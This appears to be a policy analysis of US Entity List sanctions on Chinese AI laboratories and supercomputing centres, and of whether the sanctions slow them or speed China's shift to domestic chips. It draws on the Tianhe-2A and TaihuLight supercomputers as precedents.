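# Do US sanctions on Chinese state AI institutes slow them or speed the switch to domestic chips?

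## Which institutes are sanctioned, and what would count as slowing or substitution

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive items covered by US export rules without a licence, which the department usually refuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, added Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 and 2021, and in 2025 it added two laboratories that build large AI models. American officials defend these listings as a way to keep US technology out of Chinese military work. Critics reply that a laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, will buy from Huawei instead, and that its money will help China build the kind of chips the US is trying to withhold.

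The word "sanctions" covers several things. A Chinese institute today may be subject to its own listing, US limits on chip sales to China as a whole, a new rule on rented computing, and instructions from its own government. If its research slows or it moves to Chinese chips, any of these could be the cause.

### The institutes and their status

The institutes at issue are research bodies that central or local government founded, funds or steers, and that work on AI or the computing behind it.

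| Institute | What it is | Entity List status |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing laboratory that releases open AI models | On the list since 25 March 2025 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen laboratory for networks, computing and AI | On the list since 6 January 2025 |
| National supercomputing centres | State sites that give researchers and companies time on very large machines | Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin since February 2015; Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou since 8 April 2021 |
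| Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) | National research academy, whose institutes include those of Computing Technology and of Automation | Separate entries for some institutes; status of these two open |
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou laboratory for AI and computing, with provincial backing | Open; absent from the 2025 rules described below |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai laboratory behind the open InternLM models | Open; absent from the 2025 rules described below |

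The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng Laboratory and six other Chinese bodies, most of them in optics. BIS accused the seven as a group of acquiring US items for military modernisation and of having ties to work such as hypersonic weapons and the modelling of weapons damage. It did not specify which of them had done what, so the public case against Peng Cheng itself is thin.

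In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called its listing a mistake and described itself as "non-governmental" and non-profit, as Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. It says it has released around 200 open models, which have been downloaded nearly 600 million times. The "non-governmental" label is arguable, since BAAI has had government support from the start.

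Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) names the four supercomputing centres in the later round. BIS lists CAS institutes individually, not the academy as a whole, so an exporter cannot infer from one institute's listing whether another is listed. BIS added an optics institute in Changchun in the same rule as Peng Cheng, then two more institutes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). It cited the National Time Service Center for space and quantum work, and the Aerospace Information Research Institute for links to companies behind China's high-altitude balloons.

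Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the two CAS computing institutes, marked "open" in the table, do not appear among the additions in any of these rules, but BIS issues many such rules and another could have added them. Confirming their status requires checking the consolidated list under every alias (Peng Cheng's entry has five and BAAI's has four). Any comparison that uses these institutes as the unsanctioned group depends on that check.

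### What a listing forbids

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so entries tend to stay. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation's activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. BIS can then publish the listing as a final rule without prior notice.

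A supplier needs a licence to send BAAI any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers even ordinary equipment that an unlisted laboratory could buy without a licence. An American-made server is subject to the regulations wherever it is. So are some foreign-made goods, if they contain a large share of American parts or are the direct product of certain American technology, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019), a client note on an earlier round of supercomputing listings. The licence requirement also applies to re-exports from third countries and transfers inside China, so a Chinese distributor cannot lawfully pass a server on to BAAI without a licence.

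BAAI's entry, unlike Peng Cheng's, carries a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain items that factories outside the United States make with American technology or equipment. The likely target is foreign chip factories, because BIS accuses BAAI of developing chips. A plant in Taiwan could need a US licence to make a BAAI design even if no American company handled the order.

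A listing does not take away chips the institute already owns. It applies to the named body and its aliases, but not automatically to companies that body owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in September 2025 to cover such affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. BIS also held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading, an institute that could not buy a chip could still rent one abroad.

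Buyers can also evade the rules by redirecting chips after import or using shell companies to hide who is using them, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out. An institute may therefore have more chips than it can lawfully obtain, so studies that infer its compute (the processing power it can use to train and run models) from the rules alone will tend to overstate the loss.

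### Four pressures that look alike from outside

The listing is the narrowest of the four. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that measures against named entities made up most of the American effort on semiconductors during the first Trump administration. Such measures alone cannot keep up with China's rapid construction and complicated corporate structures, as McGuire (2025) told a congressional committee in testimony about chipmaking.

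Countrywide chip controls, which began in October 2022, restrict advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for any buyer in China, regardless of the buyer's conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024 and added checks on chip factories in January 2025, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). Since November 2023, the licence requirement has applied to buyers headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

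The rule on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping Chinese users from getting round the limits on physical shipments by using data centres in third countries. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

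The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A research group could do a lot with that many chips, but it could not train a frontier model. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Almost nothing in the record so far can be an effect of this rule.

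The remaining pressure comes from Beijing, which instructs state-funded buyers to prefer Chinese chips and wanted a domestic chip industry well before BAAI's listing. BIS acknowledged this in January 2025, when it listed the chip designer Sophgo and others as companies acting "at the behest of Beijing" to further advanced chip production in China. If a laboratory installs Huawei's Ascend chips because a ministry told it to, that is domestic substitution (a Chinese product replacing a foreign one), but the Entity List may have had little to do with it. Beijing's instructions are themselves partly a response to American controls, so an analyst can fairly attribute some of that switch to the controls as a whole, though attributing it to BAAI's own listing is much harder.

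### How much BAAI's listing added

By the time it was listed, BAAI already needed a licence to import Nvidia's best chips. The countrywide rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The added effect of the listing is the difference between what BAAI could obtain and what an unlisted Chinese laboratory could.

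In March 2025 the most important item in that gap was probably the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent, a large internet company, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, and judges that this very likely breached a separate rule on supercomputers. So even the legal advantage of being unlisted was somewhat uncertain. The rest of the gap consisted of ordinary servers, instruments and software, plus whatever BAAI might have ordered from foreign chip factories.

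In April 2025, a few weeks after BAAI's listing, the US began to require licences for H20 sales to anyone in China, and for a while unlisted laboratories were not much better placed than listed ones to buy Nvidia's AI chips. The gap between them widened on 15 January 2026, when BIS moved the H200, a much stronger chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers who meet certain conditions, as described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

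One of those conditions is that the chips do not go to a "proscribed party", in the wording of ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also requires buyers to screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties. An unlisted laboratory thus gained a possible legal route to the H200, directly or through a Chinese cloud company, while BAAI and Peng Cheng did not. On paper, their listings therefore put them at a greater disadvantage in 2026 than when they were first imposed, though how much greater depends on how many H200s Chinese buyers actually receive.

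A fair test of the listing's effect compares BAAI with a similar Chinese laboratory that is not on the list. If BAAI trails an American laboratory that has far more compute, most of the chip-related part of that gap comes from the countrywide controls, which BAAI would face even if it were not listed.

### Slowing, substitution, and how to tell

Slowing means an institute does less, or does it later, than it would have without the sanction. A slowed institute can still improve. AI models have improved nearly everywhere, so a BAAI model that beats its predecessor is weak evidence that the listing did not slow BAAI.

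The most direct outcome is compute, meaning how many chips an institute can use, how fast they are, and whether it owns or rents them. A listing leaves installed chips in place, so the loss may show up only when the institute needs a larger cluster or its old one wears out. An institute could therefore work normally for a year after a listing and still be seriously affected later.

Most people care mainly about the pace and quality of models, but these are a noisier measure. A laboratory can fall behind because its budget shrank, its best people left or it chose another line of research. Model releases also don't reflect everything Washington wanted to achieve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) states that the computing-related aim of the March 2025 round was to restrict high-performance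 computing and quantum technology for military uses. A listing could achieve some of that without affecting BAAI's open models.

The natural measure of substitution is the share of an institute's work that runs on Chinese chips. It matters whether those chips trained a model from scratch or only ran one trained on Nvidia hardware, which is easier. A rising share can also hide a loss of computing power. Suppose an institute would have had 1,000 units of computing on Nvidia chips but instead gets 400 units on Ascend chips. It now uses only domestic chips, but it has lost 60 per cent of its compute. Someone could accurately cite the first fact as evidence that the sanction backfired, or the second as evidence that it worked.

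The other outcome to track is whether institutes can keep their researchers, using departures, hiring and joint papers with foreign colleagues. A listing doesn't bar anyone from working at BAAI, but researchers who want a large computing cluster or an international career may prefer to work elsewhere.

Slowing and substitution can also affect different parties at different times. BAAI might lose access to good hardware for two years while Huawei gains a customer. That business might help Huawei improve its next chip, which might mostly benefit laboratories that were never on the list. People who disagree about the policy could accept all of this and still differ over how much work BAAI loses in the meantime and how much its orders add to a chip industry that Beijing was going to support anyway.

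### The comparison nobody can observe

Any estimate of the listing's effect on BAAI depends on what would have happened without it, and there is no clean way to establish that. A before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 and of the other listings made the same day in March. BIS listed 80 entities in that round, including six subsidiaries of Inspur, a major Chinese server maker, so a laboratory's suppliers could lose American parts at the same time as the laboratory.

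Comparing listed laboratories with unlisted ones is difficult because BIS picks organisations that it believes do military or chip work, and those may have had their own reasons to move to Chinese hardware early. Politics also affects the choice. A US interagency panel approved listings for the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), citing Reuters. DeepSeek's absence from the list at that point therefore did not mean that officials had cleared it.

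Such companies can also anticipate a listing. If they stockpile foreign chips or switch to domestic ones in advance, they will resemble the listed institutes, and comparing the two groups will understate the effect of a listing. Averaging across cases won't help much, because only two AI laboratories have clear 2025 listings, less than three months apart.

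## Why denial could slow an institute, and why it could speed domestic chips

With so few cases to compare, much of the dispute is about how a sanction is supposed to work. The sanction first leaves a laboratory with an order for American chips that no supplier can fill. People who expect sanctions to slow research look at what happens to the laboratory, while those who expect a faster switch to domestic chips look at where it spends the money instead.

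### From missing chips to missing experiments

If a laboratory wants 5,000 Nvidia chips and can't get them, it can keep using its old ones or buy Chinese ones. In an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Huawei's Ascend 910C at a half to a third of Nvidia's H200 on measures such as speed and memory. Huang answered that Chinese buyers use twice as many. That works only if the extra chips are for sale, and it still costs more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Chinese firms need more chips, more power and larger data centres for the same result.

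The laboratory must also move its software. Much AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so engineers have to rewrite the parts tuned to it and track down faults in Huawei's less mature tools, which takes time away from research. Even Huang, who wants to sell China more chips, said such a switch takes "an enormous amount of time and energy". Patel objected that American laboratories already run their models on several makers' chips, but those laboratories can afford large engineering teams.

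A listed institute can also lose suppliers of spare parts and technical support, and foreign collaborators may become wary of it. Smuggled chips are a poor remedy because they arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties or updates, according to FDD.

With less compute, an institute can run fewer experiments. AI researchers test many ideas at small scale before committing to a large training run. With half the compute, they can test half as many ideas, or test them at even smaller scales, where the results are less reliable. Since researchers use each round of results to choose the next experiments, a shortage this year can also lead to worse choices next year.

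All of this assumes that compute is what limits the laboratory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that. It argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a better algorithm also helps a rival with twice the chips, so it improves what a laboratory can do without closing the gap between them.

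Denial harms a laboratory less if it can rent chips abroad. An analyst interviewed in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that rented overseas computing supplies roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Within days of the announcement of the November 2026 rule restricting such rentals, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China," and forecast that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop.

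### From missing orders to a protected industry

The substitution argument is a version of what economists call the infant-industry argument, an old case for tariffs. New producers have high costs because they lack scale and experience. A tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, so customers turn to the new producers, who learn by serving them to make better and cheaper products. If all goes well, the industry can eventually survive without the tariff.

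An American export ban could do the same for Huawei. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market to expand in, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Diverted orders bring in revenue for the next chip design. Customers report faults, and their engineers write software for Ascend that the next customer can reuse. Officials give more money to an industry that they see has both buyers and a national-security purpose. The work of moving software slows the laboratory at first, but later gives it a reason to stay with Huawei.

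The best case that export controls speed the switch to domestic chips is *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, written by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. An estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014 built a lot of capacity, but domestic chips still met only about 30 per cent of Chinese demand in 2025, against a target of 70 per cent. In their view, the controls gave customers a reason to cooperate, because a company that might lose its foreign supplier wants a Chinese one ready.

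More orders help only if factories can fill them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Another order then mainly lengthens the queue. It may help pay for a new factory, but building one takes years.

The protection also has to last, or customers will go back to Nvidia. Beijing now provides part of Huawei's protection itself. By the time Washington agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong.

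Listing one institute does very little to speed the switch to domestic chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year. An order for 5,000 would be less than 1 per cent of that. A laboratory whose engineers write widely used software might help Huawei more than its orders suggest. But the revenue argument is about Tencent and Alibaba, which are affected by the countrywide controls and not by BAAI's listing.

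### Whether the tools are denied too

The comparison with a tariff is weakest on machinery, because American controls, unlike a tariff, restrict a young industry's access to the best foreign equipment. Making a modern AI accelerator requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as well as high-bandwidth memory and specialised design software. According to FDD, Washington restricts all three and China cannot reliably make them. If those restrictions held completely, Huawei could earn a lot from diverted orders and still struggle to make many more good chips.

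Some opponents of the chip bans support controls on chipmaking tools. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that blanket US restrictions on chips are hastening China's rise, but praises the US for working with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold advanced chipmaking tools. These positions are consistent because selling Nvidia's chips takes customers from Huawei, and withholding the tools limits what Huawei can offer its remaining customers. The worst combination for Washington would be to ban the chips but allow the tools, which would give Huawei both the customers and the means to supply them.

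Actual policy falls somewhere in between. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the tool controls have limited China's ability to make chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which is well behind the leading edge. But the Internet Governance Project, a research group opposed to the controls, reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level of a decade earlier. The American share of those imports fell from 23 to 9 per cent over that period, while Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore supplied most of the growth. Much of this equipment is for older kinds of chip, though some tools can also make advanced ones. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for tighter controls on tools and their subsystems, and pressure on allies to match them. David Feith later wrote for the Hudson Institute that this had not yet happened.

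### The case that controls buy time

Supporters of the controls argue that well-designed ones "delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI", in FDD's words, and give the US time to strengthen its own position, though they don't promise that controls will stop China.

Patel gave an example of why such a delay could matter. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and was withholding it while American companies fixed them. A Chinese laboratory with more compute might have built such a model first. The number of copies also matters, since a million copies of a hacking model are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China already had enough compute to train such a model. That may be true, but it doesn't address how many copies China could run.

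McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, the gap between the two companies isn't narrowing and is growing by several measures. This is good evidence that Chinese buyers are getting worse chips, but weaker evidence that the controls haven't sped up Huawei's progress, because Huawei could be falling further behind Nvidia and still be well ahead of where it would have been if its customers had kept buying American chips.

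The main weakness in the argument for delay is that the delay is hard to measure. FDD treats the black market as proof that the controls work. High black-market prices do show that buyers want chips they can't get legally, but not how much research they have lost. FDD also counts a capable Chinese model that arrives late as a success for the controls, which requires knowing when it would otherwise have arrived. The security argument is much stronger for controls on the whole country than for listing one institute, because delaying BAAI by a year does little about a dangerous Chinese model if DeepSeek can build one on schedule.

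### The case that they backfire

Huang told Patel that forcing Nvidia out of China "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese developers concentrate on Chinese hardware. He says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Shivakumar and colleagues go further, writing that US measures are "catalyzing true Chinese chip innovation", which decades of Chinese industrial policy may have failed to do.

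Their best-known example is Huawei. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and that by 2024 the company was selling new products with advanced Chinese-made chips. It also reports that Huawei used shell companies to get some 2 million chip components for its Ascend 910 processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Some of Huawei's recovery in AI therefore came from evading the controls, so Chinese factories can't be credited with all of it.

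Huang argued that Nvidia would win in China if allowed to compete, because its chips are better, but also that China would manage well without them. When Patel raised the tension between these claims, Huang replied that people who can't have the better product take the one they can get. He describes substitution fairly, but he also concedes that Chinese laboratories get something worse in the meantime.

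Chinese suppliers of chipmaking tools raised their share of the home market from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Shivakumar and colleagues think the gains came mostly in equipment for older chips, much of which China can still buy from abroad. This raises a bigger difficulty, because a ban can't directly explain why customers switch from foreign products they can still buy. Fear of a future ban can explain it, and so can Beijing's orders. According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers since December 2025.

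Good evidence supports the fear. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC then, as Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. If companies switch because they no longer trust Washington, easing the controls won't bring many of them back, and listing one more laboratory won't add much to their distrust.

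People on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. Nvidia wants to sell to the Chinese market. Dario Amodei, who argued in July 2026 that the US should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories. The tone of Nvidia's Huang has changed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee on 3 December that export compliance is "essential to protecting national security" and left out the claim that controls had built up Huawei. He was answering questions about possible chip smuggling, so the omission doesn't show that he has changed his mind.

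### The case that China would have done it anyway

Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, several years before the modern controls. Allen traces the policy back further, to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set detailed targets, including Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, before 2030.

Allen's comparison with other industries is more persuasive than the dates. The US put no export controls on solar-cell equipment or electric vehicles, yet China came to dominate solar manufacturing and built a formidable car industry. Tesla helped develop Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. So selling to China, or manufacturing there, doesn't reliably keep it dependent. Research spending at China's eight largest listed chip-tool makers grew very fast before and after the controls, though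 somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that later controls made foreign help harder to get, and that stockpiling of imported tools may have reduced demand for Chinese ones.

None of this establishes how fast China would have moved without the controls. Before them, the money spent from 2014 had done much more to advance the government's ambitions than to create customer demand. China built leading solar and car industries without being provoked, but provocation may still have made a difference in chips, which Allen considers a far more complex technology.

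Allen and Shivakumar reach different conclusions, but both accept that the controls made China want self-reliance more. They disagree about whether a lack of motivation had been holding China back. For companies choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, it probably had, since they could have bought Chinese chips earlier and mostly chose not to. For lithography, the obstacle is a lack of know-how, and Beijing already badly wanted to acquire it.

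The argument that controls buy time also depends on whether China would have pursued self-reliance just as hard without them. If it would have, the controls did not speed the switch to domestic chips, and any slowing is a gain for Washington. If they sped up the switch even a little, supporters have to show that the delay was worth the faster switch.

### The Cold War comparison

The US and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of CoCom and its lessons for China policy, cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. It also describes large-scale smuggling and espionage, and concludes that the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy couldn't absorb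 and spread the technology it did obtain. Soviet plant managers, for example, had British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns.

China is much better than the Soviet Union was at learning from foreign technology, so similar controls might delay it less. The Soviet case also partly supports Huang's argument, because imported Western equipment left parts of Soviet industry dependent on more imports. But Tesla's experience in China suggests that Chinese companies would be less likely to stay dependent.

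### How long catching up could take

An example with invented numbers shows how the disagreement depends on how fast China's compute grows under sanctions. Suppose that without sanctions China would have 100 units of compute today and double it every year. Under sanctions it has 50, but its domestic supply grows faster. If its compute under sanctions multiplies by *g* each year, it reaches the level it would have had without them after *t* years, when 50 × *g*^*t* = 100 × 2^*t*. This gives *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln(*g*/2).

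| Yearly growth of sanctioned compute (illustrative) | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| 2 times | Never |
| 2.1 times | 14.2 |
| 2.2 times | 7.3 |
| 2.5 times | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 1.7 |

Small differences in growth greatly change the answer. If shortages of tools and memory hold growth to 2.1 times a year, the sanctions look effective for more than a decade. At 3 times a year, they stop working before the end of the second year. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to choose between these rows with confidence, and it is possible that none of these rates can last.

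Sanctioned China takes 7.3 years to catch up, but its delay is never longer than a year. It starts one doubling behind, so it initially reaches any given level of compute a year late. With its compute growing 2.2 times a year, that delay shrinks by about seven weeks annually. The absolute gap still grows for almost six years, from 50 units to more than 700, because both totals are rising so fast. A supporter of the controls could correctly point to the growing gap, and a critic to the shrinking delay.

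The value of a delay of a year or less depends on what happens during it. In Patel's view, it could determine who repairs their software before a powerful hacking model spreads. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, denies that AI is a race with a finish line, and on that view a few months' lead is not worth losing a market.

The example describes China as a whole. Being listed gives BAAI no advantage over an unlisted Chinese laboratory, however fast Huawei improves, because both can buy the same Huawei chips.

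## The supercomputing precedent: Chinese centres after the 2015 chip ban

Three Chinese supercomputing centres have been on the Entity List since 2015, ten years longer than BAAI or Peng Cheng Laboratory. A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem, such as a climate model or a weapons simulation. The TOP500 project has ranked the largest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, so outsiders can follow what happened to the sanctioned centres up to the point when China stopped submitting its best machines. The early years of this record are especially useful because Washington had not yet imposed countrywide chip controls. Unlisted Chinese centres could still buy from Intel, so a listing made a large difference to what an institute could get.

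### The upgrade Intel could not supply

Tianhe-2, at the national centre in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013. It scored 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion arithmetic operations a second) on Linpack, the test that decides the ranking. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built it from Intel processors and Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, which handle the heaviest arithmetic. Intel discounted the chips by nearly 70 per cent, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). The plan for 2015 was to double the machine's peak speed to 110 petaflops with more Intel parts.

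A Federal Register notice of 18 February 2015 added NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. The Commerce Department cited the use of Tianhe-2 and an older machine, Tianhe-1A, in "nuclear explosive activities", and refused to let Intel keep supplying the centres. The department had stopped the shipments by April (Thesigers, *High performance computing in US-China relations*, 2015).

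The Guangzhou centre's listing was milder on paper than BAAI's. Its entry, reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, provides for case-by-case review of licence applications, whereas BAAI faces a presumption of denial. Officials still refused the Intel parts for the upgrade.

The loss to ordinary science was probably small at first. In June 2014 Tianhe-2 had 120 clients, who used only 34 per cent of its capacity, and Thesigers blamed weak software and high running costs. With two-thirds of the machine idle, the centre didn't urgently need more capacity. The upgrade mattered more to anyone whose simulations could fill the whole computer, possibly including the weapons researchers Washington was worried about.

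### TaihuLight was already on its way

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place, this time with Chinese processors. It came from a different developer and stood at a different centre, in Wuxi, which BIS did not list until 2021. It may therefore not have been a response to Washington's ban on Intel's chips a year earlier.

TaihuLight scored 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. It used ShenWei processors. An earlier ShenWei chip had powered Sunway BlueLight, which the same developer installed in Jinan in 2011. In the TOP500 article *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) judged that the embargo "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei parts.

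The engineering supports that judgement. The 2011 chip had 16 cores and a top speed of about 140 gigaflops (billions of operations a second), while the TaihuLight chip had 260 cores and a top speed of just over 3,000. The Wuxi centre had 40,960 of these chips working sixteen months after the 2015 listings, which is very little time to design a processor, manufacture it in quantity and build a computer around it.

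TaihuLight's memory was small for its speed and of an older type. It had about 1.3 petabytes for more than 10 million cores, less than a Japanese machine roughly a tenth as fast. Still, two scientific programs ran on it at 30 to 40 petaflops, and the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who helps run the TOP500, concluded that it was "not just a stunt machine".

TaihuLight is good evidence that Beijing wanted its own processors before Washington blocked sales of American ones, but we can learn little from it about what a listing does. The ban gave Washington so little leverage over Chinese supercomputing as a whole partly because China already had a second line of machines, including TaihuLight, that didn't use Intel chips.

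### Tianhe-2A is the better test

At Guangzhou, the ban blocked Intel accelerators that the institute was expecting to install. NUDT replaced them with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and called the upgraded computer Tianhe-2A. HPCwire (2017) reported that when NUDT's engineers presented the upgrade in September 2017, the work was about a quarter complete and they expected to finish in November.

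The new machine had a peak of 95 petaflops, against the 110 planned for 2015. If the Intel upgrade would have arrived on time, at the end of 2015, the listing deprived the centre of about half its planned capacity for two years and about 14 per cent after that. But the Intel upgrade might also have been late, as NUDT's own replacement was; the university had hoped to install it by 2016. A delay of one to two years seems a fair estimate.

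Dongarra wrote that NUDT took "about two years" to design and install the replacement, which he found impressive. Each Matrix-2000 had 128 cores and reached about 2.5 teraflops (trillions of operations a second), roughly the level of Intel's newest Xeon Phi. NUDT also had to write an operating system, drivers and programming tools for it. The engineers told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the chip but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

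The ban led the Guangzhou centre to replace Intel's accelerators, but the machine kept Intel's main processors. Each of its 17,792 nodes (the separate computers inside it) paired two Matrix-2000 chips with two older-generation Intel processors.

The two-year figure probably understates how long the replacement chip took to develop. Lu Yutong, the director of the Guangzhou centre, presented a plan for Tianhe-2A at a conference in Frankfurt in mid-2015, about five months after the listing and three after Intel's shipments stopped. Dongarra noted that most of what her slide contained later appeared in the Matrix-2000. Five months is hardly enough to settle the design of a 128-core accelerator from scratch, so NUDT had probably started earlier, either as insurance or because it wanted its own chip anyway.

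If so, a working installation came roughly two years after the listing, and the design took longer. This weakens the claim that the ban created a Chinese accelerator. The ban more plausibly made an existing project urgent and guaranteed it a customer. Without the ban, NUDT could have finished the Matrix-2000 and still bought Intel's chips for its largest machine.

NUDT lost one or two years, but that figure may not apply to other institutes, because NUDT was already developing a replacement and had experienced chip designers. An institute with neither would have waited longer or bought from someone else.

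### What the 2019 and 2021 listings cost

By 2017 China had three competing designs for an exascale computer, one that can perform a million trillion operations a second. NUDT had the Tianhe line, the developers in Wuxi had Sunway, and the company Sugon was working with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) targeted all three. It added Sugon and Wuxi's Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military, and expanded NUDT's existing entry.

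The Jiangnan Institute had designed TaihuLight's main chips, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). The same round of listings included the chip designer Hygon, which the US rule spells "Higon", and two of its affiliates. Sugon was Hygon's majority owner, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), and export licence applications for all five new entries faced a presumption of denial.

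The three designs depended on American technology to very different degrees. Sunway had its own processors, and Tianhe had recently replaced Intel's accelerators. Sugon had the most to lose because its design used processors from Hygon, which had set up two joint companies with AMD and developed its chips from AMD's designs. By late 2021 the Sunway and Tianhe exascale machines were running and Sugon's was behind schedule. This pattern is consistent with sanctions slowing an institute in proportion to what it still buys from America. But with only one machine at each level of dependence, ordinary engineering trouble could have produced the same result.

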